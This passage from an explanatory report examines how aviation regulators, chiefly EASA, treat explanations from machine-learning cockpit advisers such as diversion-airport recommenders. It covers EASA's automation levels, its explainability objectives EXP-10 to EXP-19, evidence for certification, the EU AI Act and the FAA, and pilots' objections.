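Asking pilots to work in silence creates a different problem, because the Hanover measure depended on what they said. A silent pilot who considered the traffic and still preferred Hanover would look the same as one who never thought of it. A simulated air traffic controller would help, because pilots could call to ask about delays, as they would on a real flight, and researchers could see from the radio log who had thought of the traffic. The researchers could then interview the pilots while replaying the flight. Some pilots would probably invent tidier reasons than they had at the time, but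 the interview could not affect their choice of airport.

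## What do aviation regulators ask of explanations?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves new aircraft designs for the EU, wants explanations that let pilots judge whether a recommendation is appropriate. It set out this expectation in March 2024 in the second issue of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. The guidance doesn't name a format that achieves this or set a pass mark. It isn't law, but it gives companies an early view of what EASA may require before approving their software. The binding rules were still in draft in September 2026.

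### Which level a diversion tool belongs to

EASA sorts AI applications by how much authority the software has:

| Level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The user, with better information | A display that makes nearby traffic easier to see |
| 1B, assistance | The user, with help in choosing | An assistant that proposes a diversion airport |
| 2A, cooperation | The software does set tasks under the user's oversight | Automatic preparation of the aircraft for the approach |
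| 2B, collaboration | Both, sharing a goal and dividing tasks as they go | A virtual copilot for a single pilot |
| 3A, advanced automation | The software, though a person can override it | Several aircraft with one operator on the ground |
| 3B, full autonomy | The software alone | A flight with no human operator |

EASA has since added a Level 0 for software that analyses information in the background and has no user.

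An airport adviser is therefore Level 1B. The assistant that worked through the engine checklist by itself in the study by Saunders and colleagues would be Level 2.

EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit displays sufficient for Level 1A, and its specific requirements for explanations begin at Level 1B. A tool like the continuous support in the Hamburg scenario, which rates airports without recommending one, is hard to classify. A manufacturer could argue that such a tool only augments what the pilot sees and so belongs at Level 1A, but the red highlight on Berlin's runway influenced pilots much as a recommendation would.

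The 2024 guidance also covers only machine learning. It would apply to the rule learners at the German Aerospace Center but not to NASA's planners or the scoring software in the Hamburg scenario, which use formulas written by people. A pilot looking at a ranked list of airports can't tell which kind of software produced it, and a missing factor is equally dangerous in both.

### One explanation for investigators, another for pilots

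EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. *Development and post-operational* explainability is for engineers, certification and maintenance staff, and accident investigators, who need to know how inputs affect outputs, where the model performs badly and whether its training data were biased. An engineer could use Shapley values from thousands of test flights for this.

EASA also expects the company to provide a way to record the software's inputs, outputs and interactions with the crew, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what happened before an accident. Recordings made on board an aircraft have to be stored in memory that survives a crash. An airline could use similar records to see which recommendations its crews reject.

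*Operational* explainability is for the person using the system. EASA gives three reasons for it: building trust, helping users anticipate what the software will do, and helping them understand what it did. The detailed objectives imply a fourth, which is catching bad advice. EASA also acknowledges that some explanations shouldn't raise trust, such as a warning that the software has failed.

### What the pilot's explanation has to do

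The guidance has ten objectives for operational explainability. Here, the *applicant* is the company seeking approval. The examples for an airport adviser are invented.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out what needs explaining for each relevant output | The ranking needs reasons, but an airport's position on the map doesn't |
| EXP-11 | Make explanations clear and unambiguous | "Over crosswind limit" instead of a red arrow |
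| EXP-12 | Give users what they need to judge whether the advice is appropriate | "Crosswind 28 knots, limit 25" |
| EXP-13 | Match the detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust | One line during a fire, a full comparison when there is time |
| EXP-14 | Let users change the level of detail if the display allows it | A setting for short or full reasons |
| EXP-15 | Decide when explanations appear | Reasons appear with the ranking, before the crew chooses |
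| EXP-16 | Provide an explanation or more detail on request | Tapping the rating opens the weather report |
| EXP-17 | Make sure the explanation is valid | No mention of light traffic if the software ignores traffic |
| EXP-18 | Train users to respond when the software is unsure or outside its limits | Crews practise choosing an airport without the ranking |
| EXP-19 | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time to act | "Ranking not valid with a jammed rudder" |

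EASA suggests six things an explanation could include: the goal behind the recommendation, the assumptions and context of the software's training, its reasoning, the circumstances it considered, the trade-offs it made, and the sources of its data. Listing the circumstances considered could help pilots notice an omission such as the traffic at Hanover, and naming the data sources is close to what airline pilots requested in the German interviews. EASA presents all six only as examples, so an applicant could leave any of them out.

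EASA recognises that a long explanation takes up attention and a very short one may confuse the pilot. Two of its suggestions about the level of detail are doubtful, however. It expects experienced users to need less detail, but even experienced pilots have little practice at diversions. It also says that users who trust a system may accept shorter explanations. They probably will, but they are also the users most likely to miss an error, so a display that gave less detail as trust grew would make checking harder for the pilots who already check least.

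Explanation can come at different *times*, starting with training. EASA calls what users learn there "latent explainability", because they can use it later to work out for themselves why the software did something. When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in explaining until afterwards, which is how pilots already deal with collision avoidance commands. But if software is about to do something that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand.

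*Validity* gets a single sentence, with no suggested way to demonstrate it. It could mean that the explanation is faithful to the software's calculation or that it is right about the flight. These can differ, as they did with the damaged rudder. An applicant could probably demonstrate faithfulness with software tests alone, but whether the explanation is right about the flight depends on the model itself.

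The warnings depend on what EASA calls the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers built and tested the model. If that range excludes a damaged rudder and the aircraft reports the damage, the software can warn the crew. It cannot warn them about a factor missing from its inputs, such as the traffic at Hanover.

### What evidence would be enough?

For large airliners, applicants must already satisfy CS 25.1302, a rule on cockpit design. The design must make crew errors less likely and help crews deal with those that still happen. EASA considers this rule a valid starting point for Level 1 software. Under the rule's accompanying guidance, applicants can use several kinds of evidence, from written descriptions of the design to simulator tests with pilots.

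In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that an authority could put to an applicant:

- What decision may the software influence, and what should nobody use it for?
- Does the validation evidence cover abnormal and borderline conditions as well as normal ones?
- How does the applicant handle explanations, overrides and training?
- Is the role expected of the human realistic when something goes wrong?

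These are good questions for a diversion tool, but the paper doesn't say what would count as a good answer. It calls for a level of explanation "fit for the safety and operational context". It also covers the newer draft rules and the newer concept paper, but mentions no required format or measure of success in either.

The 2024 guidance also doesn't rank probabilities, reasons and causes in its section on operational explainability. The suggested way to comply with EXP-12 mostly repeats the objective: an explanation is relevant if its receiver can use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate.

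Leaving the format open is sensible because the experiments on pilots haven't found one that works best, and a format that suits advice about ice on the wings may not suit advice about a closed airport. The lack of a measure of success is a problem, though. An applicant could show that a dozen pilots liked the display and found it clear, but that would be little evidence that they could spot a bad recommendation. Taken literally, EXP-12 calls for a test that gives pilots both good and bad advice and counts how often they accept each, but the guidance doesn't state this explicitly.

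EASA also limits the risk by restricting where machine learning can be used. Aviation engineers grade software from A to E by how much harm its failure could cause, with A for failures that could be catastrophic. For now, EASA accepts models trained on labelled examples only at grade C or below, and models that learn without labels only at grade D. These limits keep the least proven software out of the most critical functions, however good its explanations are.

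EASA's newest concept paper may give applicants a reason to measure crews' decisions. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, EASA proposes lowering the required grade by one step if the AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A minimum grade would still apply, and the grade would not be lowered for the most catastrophic failures. An airport adviser would presumably need evidence that crews choose better airports with it to qualify. No published experiment has yet shown this for an explained recommendation.

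### The state of the rules

EASA is writing the rules under a task called RMT.0742. EASA describes the task as having three parts: a general framework for trustworthy AI, guidance on how to comply with it, and adaptations of the rules for individual aviation domains.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published the first draft as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It covers Level 1 (assistance to humans) and Level 2 (human-AI teaming). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026. EASA's rulemaking system still listed the draft as awaiting responses to those comments when the agency held its annual AI conference in Cologne in September.

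A second proposal will connect the general framework to existing rules for individual domains. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. An applicant with a cockpit tool needs this second proposal to know how the general requirements fit with rules such as CS 25.1302.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last one planned under its current AI roadmap. The draft extends the paper to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and to symbolic AI (which reasons from stored knowledge). According to the blog post, the draft keeps the split between explanations for users and explanations for engineers and investigators.

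### How the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety law so that future aviation rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements.

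Two of those requirements concern explanations. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. This comes closer to appropriate reliance than EASA's three reasons for giving users explanations. But people can be aware of overreliance and still rely on a system too much, and neither article sets a test. EASA's slides on the proposal show that the agency moved overreliance into the human factors part of its framework.

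The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the aviation law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the final version moves the start of the Act's duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. EASA's timetable matters more for cockpit software, because the duties apply to aircraft through aviation rules.

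### The United States and the standards bodies

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a cockpit design rule that closely matches CS 25.1302, so an airport adviser would face similar questions about clarity and crew error in the US. The FAA's main statement on AI, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), is a strategy and imposes no requirements. The agency wants to introduce AI step by step, rely on industry standards where possible, and treat software that keeps learning in service differently from software whose training has finished.

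The FAA also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, whereas EASA describes Level 2B software as a teammate that can negotiate and argue with the user. This difference could affect explanations, because software that argues for its recommendation may be harder to reject than a table of figures. Even so, the FAA helped EASA develop its draft as part of a group that included Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

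Standards bodies are focusing on how engineers build and verify the software. Standards such as DO-178 assume that engineers write down what a program must do and then check the code against it. A model that learns from data doesn't fit this process, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls the existing standards insufficient for it. A joint group from EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States has been working on a standard for machine learning. EASA said in 2024 that it would use such work to complete its suggested methods of compliance. A better development process can make wrong recommendations rarer, but it doesn't show whether pilots notice the ones that remain.

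### What pilots object to

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says humans should remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. That position conflicts with Level 2, where software may select and carry out actions under the pilot's oversight. A Level 1B system that advises pilots on airports would not have that authority.

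The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA is less strict and wants applicants to open the black box as far as practicable, but accepts that this won't always be possible and that they may have to reduce the remaining risk by other means. The disagreement matters most for models that need a second program to explain them.

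The third objection is that software may reach its limits and stop answering, or invent an answer, without alerting the pilot. EXP-19 addresses this, provided the software can detect that it has reached its limits.

In the same article, EASA says explainability and human-centred design are key to ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations and can step in safely. It also points to the initial limits on how critical AI functions may be and a ban on safety-related software that keeps learning in service. These statements cover some of the association's concerns but aren't a direct reply to the association.
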